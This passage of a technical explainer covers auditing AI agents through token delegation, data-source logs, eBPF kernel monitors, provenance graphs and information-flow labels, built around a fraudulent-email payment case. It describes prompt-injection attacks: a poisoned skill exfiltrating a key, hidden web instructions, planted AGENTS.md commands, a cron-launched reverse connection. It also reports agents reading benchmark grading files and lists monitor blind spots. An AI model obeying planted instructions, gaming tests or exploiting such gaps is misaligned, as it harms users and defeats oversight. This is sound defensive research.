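The outermost actor makes the current request, and the inner ones are earlier actors. A log that keeps the whole field would preserve the chain of delegation that ordinary logs lose. Under the standard, though, earlier actors are informational only, and the data source must ignore them when deciding whether to allow access.

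RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, where the new token names the employee but not the agent. The log then looks like the first line in the table. A company can therefore use token exchange and still have no record of its agents, so an auditor should ask to see an actual token. Even when the token names the agent, the database must copy that name into its log. Many databases never receive the token, because a web application connects to them under a single login of its own.

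Even a log line with both names shows only that the agent held the employee's authority, not that the employee wanted this particular read. The employee asked for a payment, but a token with broad enough permissions would also cover the staff file. The line doesn't identify the run either. If employee 118 had started three tasks that morning, an auditor could tell them apart only if the database also logged the trace identifier.

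### Current work on agent identity

Standards for agents are still at an early stage. In 2025, developers submitted a draft OAuth extension to the standards body. It would have the employee approve access for `ap-agent` specifically, and the resulting token would name both the employee and the agent.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers link all tokens derived from one sign-in and show the link in customers' logs. This would also help with agents, because an agent may use a dozen tokens in one task and an auditor could trace them all to the employee's sign-in.

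Identifying the agent in the log is harder with outside services, because they generally accept only their own tokens. If the agent reads a file in Google Drive with the employee's Google token, Google may log only the employee. Auth0 sells a token store that records when an agent fetches a token, but acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The auditor still has to match the fetch in Auth0's log with the read in Google's. AWS classifies fetches from its own token store for agents as CloudTrail data events, which CloudTrail records only if somebody has turned on that logging.

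Auth0 also recommends a separate approval for sensitive steps. The agent's request goes to the employee's phone, and the agent receives a token for the step only if the employee agrees. The login server logs the request and the answer. In the payment example, this log would show whether anyone approved the €9,400 without relying on the agent's account. If the bank connection accepted no other token, the agent also could not have skipped the approval, regardless of what the stored note contained.

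### What the source cannot record

The largest gap in logging at the data source comes from copies. Many companies build a search index of their documents for agents to use. A program reads every document, often at night and under its own account, and copies the text into the index. When an agent later searches the index, the document store's log shows only the indexing program's read. If somebody has corrected a document since then, the agent may receive the old text. The index needs its own log and has to enforce each document's permissions, because the agent's searches don't go through the document store. Copies saved by the agent's software cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

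A database log usually records the query but not the rows it returned. Suppose the agent searched for suppliers whose names begin with "Nord", the database returned 40 rows, and the agent's software kept the first ten. The log wouldn't show which suppliers reached the model. Running the query again wouldn't help much if the table has changed since.

Each source also records only its own part of the run. The supplier database could log the read of account A (R2) and the change to account B (A1), both under the same agent's name. An auditor couldn't tell from that log why the change was made, because the email is in the mail server's log and the payment is in the bank's. They would have to combine all three with the agent's own log.

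If the agent reads a public web page with a planted instruction, the log of that read is on the website owner's server, and the auditor is unlikely to get it. Reads of a company's own public files can also be missing from its audit logs. Google Cloud, for example, writes no audit entries for files that anyone can open without logging in.

Finally, the source can't record reads of a file after the agent has downloaded it; only the computer running the agent can. Microsoft warns that an intruder who copies a mailbox to a computer and disconnects from the internet can read it without creating more log entries. Similarly, if an agent saves the supplier list to its own disk and then opens it 50 times or gives it to a script, the database's log will show only one read.

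## Recording reads in the operating system

Once the supplier list is on the agent's disk, a program can open it only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the central part of the operating system and controls files, processes and network connections. Programs also use system calls to connect to servers. A monitor that records system calls can therefore cover reads that neither the agent's software nor the database can log.

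### Reads that no tool call names

Agents that run code make many such reads. Suppose the accounts-payable agent writes and runs a script called `dedupe.py` to remove duplicate suppliers. The agent's trace shows one tool call, `python3 dedupe.py`, and whatever the script printed. If the trace includes the script's code, an auditor could read it, but the code might loop over every file in a folder. The trace wouldn't show which files were in the folder that day, or that the staff file (R5) was one of them.

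*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack. An agent uses a "skill", a folder of guidance and scripts for one type of task, to check a bibliography for fake references. An attacker has added an instruction to the skill to run `sync_cache.sh` before reporting. The agent's log shows one successful command, but the system calls show that the script uploaded the user's private login key to an outside server, then ran the check the user expected.

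Unexpected reads also turned up in ordinary runs. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. In six of them, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent had opened the benchmark's grading files in at least one run. The test results did not reveal these reads, because the answers were correct.

### What eBPF can observe

The three systems compared below use eBPF, a Linux technology for running small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel's code. As the project's *eBPF Documentation* explains, each program attaches to a "hook" and runs whenever the kernel or an application reaches that point. Linux provides ready-made hooks for system calls and network events, and developers can add probes almost anywhere else in the kernel or in an application. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier checks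 that it will always finish and won't access memory out of bounds. The verifier doesn't check what the program is for, so Linux normally lets only privileged users load eBPF programs.

Four kinds of event are useful for tracing reads:

- Process creation: which program started which. This helps to separate the agent's reads from the user's own, even if both run under the same account.
- File access: which process opened, read, wrote or renamed which file.
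- Network connections: which process contacted which address.
- Model traffic: the text that the agent sends to the model and receives back.

Model traffic is encrypted on the network, but the agent's software has to pass the plain text through an encryption library first. A probe on the library's `SSL_write` function captures each request before encryption, and one on `SSL_read` captures each reply after decryption.

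This helps auditors because each request contains the context, so they get a copy without relying on the agent's own log. In the payment run, the copy would include the email with the new account number (R3) even if the developer had left content capture switched off.

### AgentSight: matching by ancestry, time and arguments

AgentSight records model traffic and system events separately and then matches them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a process that would work like this for `dedupe.py`:

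1. A probe on the encryption library captures the model's reply, which contains the command to run the script.
2. Probes in the kernel record the start of the script and the files it opens. A filter discards events from any process that isn't the agent or one of its descendants.
3. AgentSight looks for three clues that connect the reply with the events: process ancestry, timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply) and arguments, such as a file name that appears in both the reply and a system call.
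4. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether anything looks wrong.

In one test of AgentSight, an agent was building a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the whole route from the web page to the upload. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

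But all three clues are circumstantial. A slow script may open a file ten seconds after the reply, and a common name such as `config.json` can match by coincidence. If the agent runs two commands at once, process ancestry shows that both belong to the agent but not which reply led to which read.

AgentSight's eBPF capture needs Linux and administrator rights, according to *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation from eunomia-bpf, the open-source project that maintains it. Claude Code has its encryption library built into its own program, so AgentSight has to find the right functions there. AgentSight can't trace Cursor, a desktop coding tool, through eBPF. For Cursor, and on Windows and macOS, it can read the session files that agents write, but that record is not independent of the agent.

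### Agent-Warden: a marker that spreads

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, avoid matching events afterwards. Their system puts a marker on the agent's process, and the kernel probes pass it on by four rules:

- Process to process: when a marked process starts another, the new process inherits the marker. A process also keeps its marker if it switches to running a different program.
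- Process to file: when a marked process successfully writes to a file, the file receives the marker. Agent-Warden attaches it to the inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it.
- File to process: when an unmarked process successfully reads from a marked file, the process receives the marker.
- Child to parent: when a marked child process ends, its parent receives the child's final state.

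The underlying arithmetic is simple. Each process and file has a value τ, which is 1 if it has the marker and 0 if not. When an event passes influence from u to v, the new value is

`τ(v) = τ(v) OR τ(u)`

For a write, u is the process and v is the file, and for a read they are swapped. The formula never changes a 1 back to a 0, so candidate links can only accumulate.

Agent-Warden makes updates only after an operation succeeds, so it records no link if the kernel refuses a request to open the staff file. The child-to-parent rule is deliberately loose and can create false links, because a parent may ignore everything its child produced. Cui and colleagues accept these false links to avoid losing track of short-lived helper processes. They describe a marker as a sign of causal association, which does not necessarily mean that data was passed.

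Agent-Warden's rules were tested with a prepared task. The agent started a script that wrote a file, a second process renamed the file, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same computer then read it. Langfuse, a tool that traces agents from inside their software, recorded nothing after the file left the agent's control. Agent-Warden reproduced the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the system and two types of processor. Since the task was designed to produce this chain, the result shows that the software follows its rules, but not how many false links it would create in ordinary work.

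Agent-Warden doesn't capture prompts or replies, so an auditor could learn that a file came from the agent, but not what the model had read or written beforehand.

### AgentLoupe: an identifier tied to the model's traffic

AgentLoupe, which Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe, combines AgentSight's view of model traffic with marks that stay on files. Instead of a single marker for the agent, it uses numbered identifiers:

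1. A probe on the encryption library captures a request and checks it for keywords typical of messages to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.
2. If the request begins a new prompt, the kernel gives it a new number, the `chain_id`.
3. Any process that the agent then starts inherits the number.
4. When one of these processes writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number with the file's inode. It also stores the number with network connections.
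5. When another process opens or runs the file, it receives the number.
6. AgentLoupe groups all events with the same number, together with the text of the prompt and reply.

Bao and colleagues describe the identifier as belonging to a single model interaction, but in one of their tests five interactions shared a chain. An auditor may therefore be able to identify only a user's request and the handful of model calls that followed, rather than one specific call.

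If numbers spread without limit, unrelated work would soon merge into one chain. AgentLoupe therefore assigns a new number when a process that already has one receives a new prompt, and records a pointer to the old number. It also prevents another session's number from overwriting the current one, but records the blocked transfer so an auditor can still follow the connection.

### A scheduled job an hour later

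The differences between the three systems show up when a file is used after the run that produced it has ended. Suppose the agent's script writes `paid-today.csv` at 09:20 and the agent finishes. At 10:20 a harmless job reads the file and emails the day's total to the finance manager. Cron, Linux's standard scheduler, starts this job every day, independently of the agent. If the total looks wrong, the manager will want to know where the figures came from.

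| System | At 09:20 | At 10:20 | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Records the write and matches it to the model's reply | Filters out the job, which isn't a descendant of the agent | Lost |
| Agent-Warden | Marks the file | Marks the job when it reads the file | Kept, but only to the agent |
| AgentLoupe | Stores the `chain_id` with the file | Gives the job the `chain_id` when it opens the file | Kept, back to the prompt |

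Even if AgentSight recorded the job, an hour is far outside its half-second window.

Agent-Warden might also lose the link in practice, because it keeps markers in memory. They disappear if the computer restarts or if the kernel runs short of memory and discards its record of the file. The longest gap Cui and colleagues tested was tens of seconds, so they haven't shown that a marker would last an hour on a busy server. AgentLoupe also keeps its numbers in kernel memory, and users can set them to expire, so an expiry time of 30 minutes would break this link.

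Bao and colleagues tested a hostile version of the same situation. An agent wrote a script and scheduled it with cron. The script later opened a connection that would let an attacker control the computer, and AgentLoupe traced that connection to the request that had produced the script.

The other test is closer to the case of the stored note about approvals (R4). In one session, an agent wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents load as standing guidance. A separate session later loaded the file and, after an ordinary request from the user, ran the planted command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. If the accounts-payable agent kept its memory in a local file, an auditor could use such a link to find the session in which a person, or something the agent read, introduced the note.

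These two case studies are the only evidence that AgentLoupe's links are correct. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it creates a false link or misses a real one. False links seem likely, because opening a file is enough to pass on the number. If the scheduled job opened every file in the folder but took its total from one the agent hadn't touched, AgentLoupe would still connect the total to the agent. Bao and colleagues also argue that AgentSight would miss both connections because of its design, but they leave a side-by-side test for future work.

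### How much the monitoring slows an agent down

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a synthetic workload that involved no language model and repeated the same cycle 1,000 times: start a process, run a command, read and write a file, and rename it. On average over 90 rounds, Agent-Warden slowed the workload by 0.2 to 1.1% on a computer with an AMD desktop processor and by 3.5% on a slower ARM machine.

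Bao and colleagues used Claude Code for more realistic tasks and averaged five runs of each:

| Task | Time without monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing on identifiers | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 167.1 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing and checking a small program | 100.4 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 23.0 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

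In their own tests of AgentSight on similar tasks, Zheng and colleagues found slowdowns of 3.4, 4.9 and 0.4%, with three runs each.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the time an agent takes varies so much from run to run. When Bühler and colleagues ran the same tasks ten times with their monitoring tools and ten times without, the standard deviation was between 7% and 85% of the median time. The monitored runs were often faster, which can't have been due to the monitoring. They calculated that confirming differences as small as those they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs of each kind, depending on the task. The compilation figure of 7.7% is probably the best guide to the slowdown from AgentLoupe's identifiers, since that task involves few calls to a model. For most companies, a slowdown of this size would matter less than the work of storing and searching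 the events.

### Reads the kernel record misses or can't interpret

All three systems depend on an uncompromised kernel. An intruder with administrator rights could unload the probes or feed them false information, so the agent shouldn't have those rights. AgentSight's `record` command, for example, runs the agent as an ordinary user and gives only the probes higher privileges.

Agent-Warden misses some local reads even when the kernel is sound. It doesn't detect reads through `io_uring`, a Linux feature for handling many file operations at once, or reads of files that a program has mapped into its memory. It also doesn't follow data that one process sends directly to another through a pipe, which is how shell commands are often combined.

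The kernel can't record what happens inside remote services, because they run on other computers. If `dedupe.py` queried the supplier database over the network instead of opening a local copy, the kernel's record would show a connection to the database server, but not which suppliers the script read. The auditor would need the database's own log to find that out. Even for local files, a system-call record normally contains the file's name but not its text.

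The kernel's record is also weak when the harm lies in the wording of a text. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected system calls and application records from the same 4,047 agent sessions, with about 3,500 system events per session. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to recognize attacks from either record or both. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

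| Attack | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A retrieved document manipulates the text of the answer | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The fraudulent email in the payment example resembles the document attack in that the agent uses only its usual tools and its system calls look ordinary. An auditor would have to read the email's text in the agent's own log or in the captured model traffic.

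Each of the 3,500 events also has to be assigned to the right session. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own set of processes, and recorded each container separately. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events was in the wrong session's log. Recording containers separately is simpler than matching events to sessions afterwards, but it doesn't suit an agent built into a desktop application.

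Finally, a process can read a file without its contents reaching the model. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent working on a fluid-flow solver that includes confidential files. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but the agent must not read them. The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account, so neither process ancestry nor the account name distinguishes the permitted read from the forbidden one. The two reads differ in where the text goes. The compiler turns it into machine code on the same computer, while the agent's read puts it into the model's context.

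An auditor who finds that `dedupe.py` opened the staff file should therefore search the captured model requests for the file's contents. If the contents appear there, the model received them. If they don't, the file may still have affected what the script did. The script may also have printed a conclusion drawn from the file, such as "3 employees match suppliers", which the model then read.

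## Joining reads and actions into one provenance graph

The payment run may have left records in five places: the agent's trace, the supplier database, the mail server, the bank, and the kernel of the computer that ran the agent. To find out what led to the €9,400 payment, an auditor has to work out which records describe the same event and then connect the events.

### Matching the records

Shared identifiers are the best way to match log entries. If every service logged the agent's trace identifier, the auditor can collect all the entries for run `7c1e…`. Memory keys and message numbers can similarly link entries about a single item. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) uses four exact rules to link events in agents' logs. The rules link the writing of a memory key to later reads of that key, an identifier in a tool result to later calls that contain it, a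 model's message to the tool calls in it, and a tool call to its result. They don't need a language model to judge relevance, so anyone with the log can reproduce the links.

If a service logged no identifier, the auditor has to match its entries to the agent's by time, and the two logs' clocks are probably out of sync. Suppose the agent's software sent its query for the supplier's record (R2) at 09:13:54.2 and received the answer at 09:13:54.6, while the database logged the read at 09:13:51. The database must have handled the query between those two moments, so its clock is about three seconds behind, and the auditor can shift its other entries accordingly. Clocks drift, so the auditor needs several such matches over a long run. Even with well-aligned clocks, the auditor can't tell apart two similar queries made in the same second.

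Content hashes can link two records that share a text but nothing else. If a note that one session saved in September has the same hash as the note that the payment run loaded (R4), the text is the same. But the hashes won't match if a program removed a trailing space in between. Unrelated records can also have matching hashes, since all empty files share one hash, as do all messages that contain only "done". A match on a long, distinctive text is much better evidence of a connection.

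*Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance*, a 2018 paper on recording everything a computer does, warns that a missing event can hide a real flow of information, while a wrong one can implicate a harmless program. Li (2026), who worked with a security team that receives tens of thousands of raw alerts a day, reports in *SherAgent* that missing events are common in practice. When a chain breaks off, Li's system widens its search conditions and has a language model filter the results. An investigation takes under four minutes and costs less than $0.10. Links found through a wider search are guesses, so the graph should mark them as such.

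### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM*, the data model behind the web's provenance standard, has three types of node:

- An entity is a thing, such as an email or one version of a supplier's record.
- An activity happens over a period of time, such as a model call or a bank transfer.
- An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. This can be a person or an organization as well as a program, so the employee counts as an agent too.

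Typed links join the nodes. The documentation of prov, a programming library for the standard, lists the main ones: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, one entity *was derived from* another, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. The links point from a result back to what it came from.

Each version of an item needs its own node. If the supplier's record had only one node, the graph would show that the agent used the record and then generated it, and tracing the record's origin would lead back to the record itself. With separate nodes for version 1 (account A) and version 2 (account B), the graph is acyclic, meaning no path leads back to its start.

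### Nine relations and three origins

PROV describes how things came about, but it has no link for evidence that justifies a decision. Wang and colleagues keep three of its relations, give four others a stricter meaning and add two, which makes nine. The examples below assume that the email really did cause the change of account:

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Origin of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
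| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The model call before A1 used the email | Instrumented |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The mail search generated a tool result | Instrumented |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one | The record with account B replaced the one with account A | Instrumented or inferred |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The email caused the agent to change the record | Instrumented or inferred |
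| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | Without the email, the money would have gone to account A | Inferred |
| Derive | One item's content comes from another's | The payment order's account number comes from the email | Inferred or declared |
| Support | An item gives grounds for a claim or a step | The invoice gives grounds for paying €9,400 | Inferred or declared |
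| Contradict | Two items can't both be right | The email and the supplier's record give different current accounts | Inferred or declared |
| Invalidate | New evidence makes a claim, memory or step unusable | A new approval policy makes the stored note unusable | Inferred or declared |

The last column shows how a link gets into the graph. The software records an instrumented link during the run. A person, a model or a test adds an inferred link afterwards. A declared link is the agent's own statement, for instance that it changed the account "as the supplier's email requested". Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Trigger links are usually inferred, but the software can log one if it starts the step itself, such as an automatic retry after an error.

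The graph should record where each link came from, such as a log or the agent's own explanation. Otherwise, people can't later tell logged facts from the agent's explanations or judge how reliable the graph is.

The nine relations do not include order in time. Wang and colleagues use timestamps to record it instead, because two events can be next to each other in a log and still be unrelated. In the payment run, the agent read the staff file (R5) last before changing the account. A graph that linked events just because one followed the other would link that file to the account change, even though the file had no bearing on the payment. A missing link means only that nobody has established a connection, and one may still exist.

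They also considered a relation for authorization but left it as an open candidate, since the works they surveyed express it only indirectly. This gap is awkward for payments because the graph can show an approval as an item that the payment used, but has no specific link to show that a person permitted a step.

### The graph of the payment run

Call the model call that requested the change of account D1, and the one that requested the payment D2. The software can log all of the following:

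| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| D1, a model call | R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 | A request to set the account to B |
| A1, the change of record | That request | Version 2 of the supplier's record, and a confirmation |
| D2, a model call | R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 and the confirmation | A request to pay €9,400 to account B |
| A2, the payment | That request | The bank transfer |

All four activities are associated with the accounts-payable agent, which acted for employee 118.

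An auditor can query this graph backward to look for the causes of an event, or forward to look for its consequences. *SoK*, a review by Inam, Chen and colleagues of research on system auditing, calls these backtrace and forwardtrace queries.

To find what could have led to the payment (A2), the backward query goes from A2 to the payment request, then to D2, then to everything D2 used. It returns all five reads and the confirmation of A1. Following the confirmation back through A1 and D1 leads to the same five reads. The email (R3) could therefore have supplied the account number directly, or the agent could have copied it from the confirmation.

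The forward query finds what the email could have affected. It goes from R3 to D1 and D2, then to both actions. It continues beyond the run because version 2 of the supplier's record still exists. If another run looks up the account there to pay the supplier's next invoice on 20 October, the query finds that payment too, even though the second agent never opened the email. The resulting list of payments to stop may be the most useful result for the company.

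But a forward query from the staff file returns exactly the same list.

### Every earlier read is a candidate cause

The software gives the model its whole context at every call, so each action has a path back to every earlier read. If r₁ is the number of reads before the first action, r₂ the number before the second, and so on up to the last of m actions, the number of candidate links is

`C = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ`

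For the payment run, this gives 5 + 5 = 10 edges. We assume that four of them are real: the email led to the change of account (R3 to A1), and the invoice, the email and the stored note shaped the payment (R1, R3 and R4 to A2). The other six are false, and nothing in the graph distinguishes them from the real ones.

A run with 200 reads followed by 15 actions has 3,000 candidates. If each action had two real causes, the average in the payment run, only one candidate in a hundred would be real. If the reads were spread evenly between the actions, the early actions would have fewer reads before them, but there would still be 1,600 candidates.

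Treating a path from a source to an action as proof of influence leads to many errors. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested systems on 400 scenarios, some in which content from a source affected a later action and some in which it didn't. Fides, a security system for agents that treats such a path as strong evidence, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real cases, so it was wrong about half the time. It missed cases in which the agent had reworded the content or reused it in a later session. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, which also analyzes meaning and evaluates what would have happened without the source, made 29 errors. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Fides because it is designed to block risky actions, and a false alarm does less harm there than in an audit.

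### Dependence explosion

Security researchers met this problem long before there were AI agents, and call it dependence explosion. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who kept an email program and a web browser open for 29 minutes. One of 14 emails linked to a malicious page, from which the browser downloaded a program that let an attacker in. An administrator used the system-call log to trace the program back to the browser. But the browser had received data from more than 200 connections, and the administrator couldn't tell from the log which one had delivered the program. Timing didn't help, because the connection closest in time to the download was to Google.

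Researchers have tried three main remedies, and each works less well for agents.

Lee and colleagues addressed this by splitting a long run into units. All 94 long-running programs they examined spend their time in a loop that handles one request or event after another. Their tool, BEEP, finds these loops in a program, logs the start of each pass and records when one pass hands work to another. In the browser case, this reduced the graph from 354 links to 23 and kept the correct email. An earlier method that started a new unit at each network read also removed many links, but it cut the path to the email that had started the attack.

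Agents have a loop too, but its passes aren't independent, because the context carries over. If each pass of the payment agent's loop were a unit, the graph would connect the change of account with the staff file and leave out the email. The unit has to be a whole task that starts with a fresh context. Suppose a company divides the run with 200 reads into 15 tasks, each with one action and no shared context. Each read then precedes only one action, and the 3,000 candidates fall to 200. But the agent can't then use in one task what it learned in another. If the company drew the boundaries only in the log and let the context carry over, the graph would miss real causes.

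The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) describes finer granularity as the fundamental solution and the alternatives as mitigation. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies finer granularity to agents by recording a source for each argument of a tool call. The payment's amount would then link to the invoice, and the account number to the email. The staff file would no longer be linked to the payment, but neither would the stored note, because it supplied no argument.

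| Method | Links kept in the payment run | Real causes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Link every earlier read | 10 | None |
| One unit per task | 10, since the run is a single task | None |
| One unit per pass of the loop | 1 (R5 to A1) | All four |
| One source per argument | 3 (R3 to A1, R1 and R3 to A2) | R4 to A2 |

The third remedy is pruning, which keeps the whole graph but hides the links that seem unimportant. *After the Breach* (2024), a review of incident response, describes one system whose suspicion markers fade as data moves through the computer, and another that scores events by how unusual they are. Fading would weaken the link to an old note, and nothing in the payment run is unusual, because the agent's job is to read emails, update records and pay suppliers. Deleting the less interesting events from the log is riskier. When Inam and colleagues compared eight methods of shrinking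 logs, the methods that saved more space tended to make attacks harder to detect.

Agents allow another remedy that ordinary programs don't. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes Fides, mentions a method that estimates which messages influenced a response and then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. If the staff file isn't among them, its text can't have directly shaped the new response. But the method could leave out something the agent needed, such as the finance department's reminder to phone suppliers, and it requires extra model calls while the agent is working.

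### Links through memory and sub-agents

The stored note (R4) came from an earlier run, so the backward query should continue into that run. It can if the memory store gives each note a key and version, and the earlier trace recorded the write. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each memory with its source, time, author and history, and marking whether it is a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicts between memories or checked memories against evidence.

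Continuing the trace into the earlier run also brings in that run's reads. If the agent had read 60 documents before it wrote the note, all 60 become candidates for the missing approval, even though the payment run loaded only a sentence or two.

Old content can be closer to an action than the number of steps suggests. An agent may save a malicious instruction in a note at step 6 and read the note at step 24, just before it sends an email. In 360 test runs with planted instructions, Hossain and Haldar found that the instruction was typically 23 steps from a sensitive action in time order, but only 12 along the shortest path through their graph. In a set of banking tasks, which had shorter runs and no notes, the path was shorter than the time sequence in only a third of cases. They found no clear connection between the size of the difference and whether the attack succeeded, and they describe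 the paths as possible routes of influence. Their graph also links steps because one follows another in time, which Wang and colleagues would reject.

A memory can go wrong without changing. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) considers conclusions that rest on particular versions of other items, and uses this rule:

`v passes = v's own conclusion stands AND every item v rests on passes`

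Suppose the stored note is based on version 3 of the finance policy, and the company then withdraws that version. The note now fails the rule, but its text hasn't changed. Without a further check, an agent that retrieves only the note will decide as if the policy still stood. A more capable model wouldn't help, because evidence of the withdrawal isn't in its context. With the links in place, a forward query from the withdrawn policy would find the note, and the memory store could flag it before the next payment.

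Sub-agents, to which a main agent hands parts of its task, raise the same problem within a single run. If three sub-agents each read 50 files and return one paragraph, any of the 150 files could have influenced the main agent's next action. *HADES* (2024) describes a similar explosion of possible causes across computer networks, where a single connection between two machines can link everything that happened on both. But separate contexts also rule out some causes, because a file that only one sub-agent read can't have influenced another's actions unless something carried its content across, such as a message or a shared file. The graph should therefore record each message between agents as its own item. Wang and colleagues point out that even then, the log shows only that a sub-agent sent a message, which is not enough to blame the sub-agent for the outcome.

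### PROV-AGENT, a working implementation

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's provenance model to cover prompts, model calls, responses and tools, and implements the extension in Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. When a developer adds one line above a tool's code, Flowcept records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the AI model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. Flowcept also collects records from databases, files and other software, and a central service converts all the records into one graph.

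Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. For each layer, sensors report on the print, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice is an input to the next. If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, a backward query finds the prompt, the response, the scores and the sensor data, and a forward query finds the later choices it could have affected.

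Souza and colleagues ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection to its sensors wasn't finished. They showed that the queries work, but didn't measure how many links were missing or false. They also say one query finds how a decision "influenced" later activities, although it only follows the logged *used* and *was generated by* links. A print can have thousands of layers, and since each choice feeds into the next, a forward query from layer 2 would return nearly all the layers.

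### No benchmark for the whole chain

The accuracy of these graphs is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory to actions and repairs. Each labels at most one or two of the nine relations. For example, citation benchmarks label support, and some security benchmarks label whether a source affected an action. The catalogue isn't exhaustive, and the same team chose the works and rated them without an independent check.

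Writing more test tasks wouldn't fill the gap, because somebody has to label the correct links, and experts can reasonably disagree about them. One expert might count the supplier's old record (R2) as a cause of the change to account B, since the agent had to look up the record to change it, while another might not. Replay could settle the dependence links, but Wang and colleagues say it takes one replay per candidate, which means ten for the payment run and 3,000 for the run with 200 reads.

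## Carrying source labels from reads to actions while the agent runs

An auditor usually builds a provenance graph after the run, too late to stop any payment the agent has made. The agent's software can also track sources during the run. It labels everything the agent reads with its source, carries those labels over to whatever the model writes, and checks them before each action. Security researchers call this information-flow control, or taint tracking when the labels mark untrusted data.

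### Denning's lattice model

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the method for ordinary programs. Access controls of the time could stop a program from opening a file, but didn't follow the file's contents afterwards. In Denning's model every piece of data has a security class. A combining rule, written ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several pieces, and a relation, written →, defines which classes may flow into which others. If a program computes a value from a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the operation is secure only if

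`class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)`

The combined class, called the "join", is the least restrictive one that satisfies the limits on every input. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A value computed from a medical and a financial record may go only to places cleared for both.

Denning also distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes data, from implicit flows, such as the one in `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who checks it afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment.

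Any part of a language model's context might affect any word it writes, and these effects can't be traced by examining code, the way a compiler can work out which variables affect which others. The safe default is therefore to give the output the combined label of the whole context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that this leads to "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label.

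### Labels on the payment run

A source is a tool that may bring in content the company wants to track, and a sink is a tool whose use has consequences. In the payment run, the mail search is a source, and the tools that change supplier records and send money are sinks.

Fides, the Microsoft system that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes, can use a trust label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read the data. When the software combines two items, the result gets this label:

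`(untrusted if either item is untrusted, readers₁ ∩ readers₂)`

So one untrusted item makes the whole combination untrusted, and only people who may read both items may read the result. The software then applies two rules at the sinks:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if its label is trusted.
- A tool may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

Suppose the company trusts the invoice because an employee matched it to a purchase order, and treats all email from outside as untrusted. With a single label for the whole context, the run looks like this:

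| Read | Trust | Permitted readers | Context after the read |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, invoice | Trusted | Finance, bank, supplier | Trusted; finance, bank, supplier |
| R2, supplier's record | Trusted | Finance, bank | Trusted; finance, bank |
| R3, email | Untrusted | Finance, bank, supplier | Untrusted; finance, bank |
| R4, stored note | Trusted | Finance, bank | Untrusted; finance, bank |
| R5, staff file | Trusted | Human resources | Untrusted; no one |

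When the model requests the account change (A1), its context is untrusted, so the software blocks the change. It would also block the payment (A2), and the fraud would fail.

But the software would also block a payment to the supplier's old account, A, even if the agent had ignored the email, because everything the model writes after R3 takes on the email's label. The staff file causes the same problem with confidentiality. The bank is not allowed to receive a payment order written after R5, even if the order contains nothing from the file.

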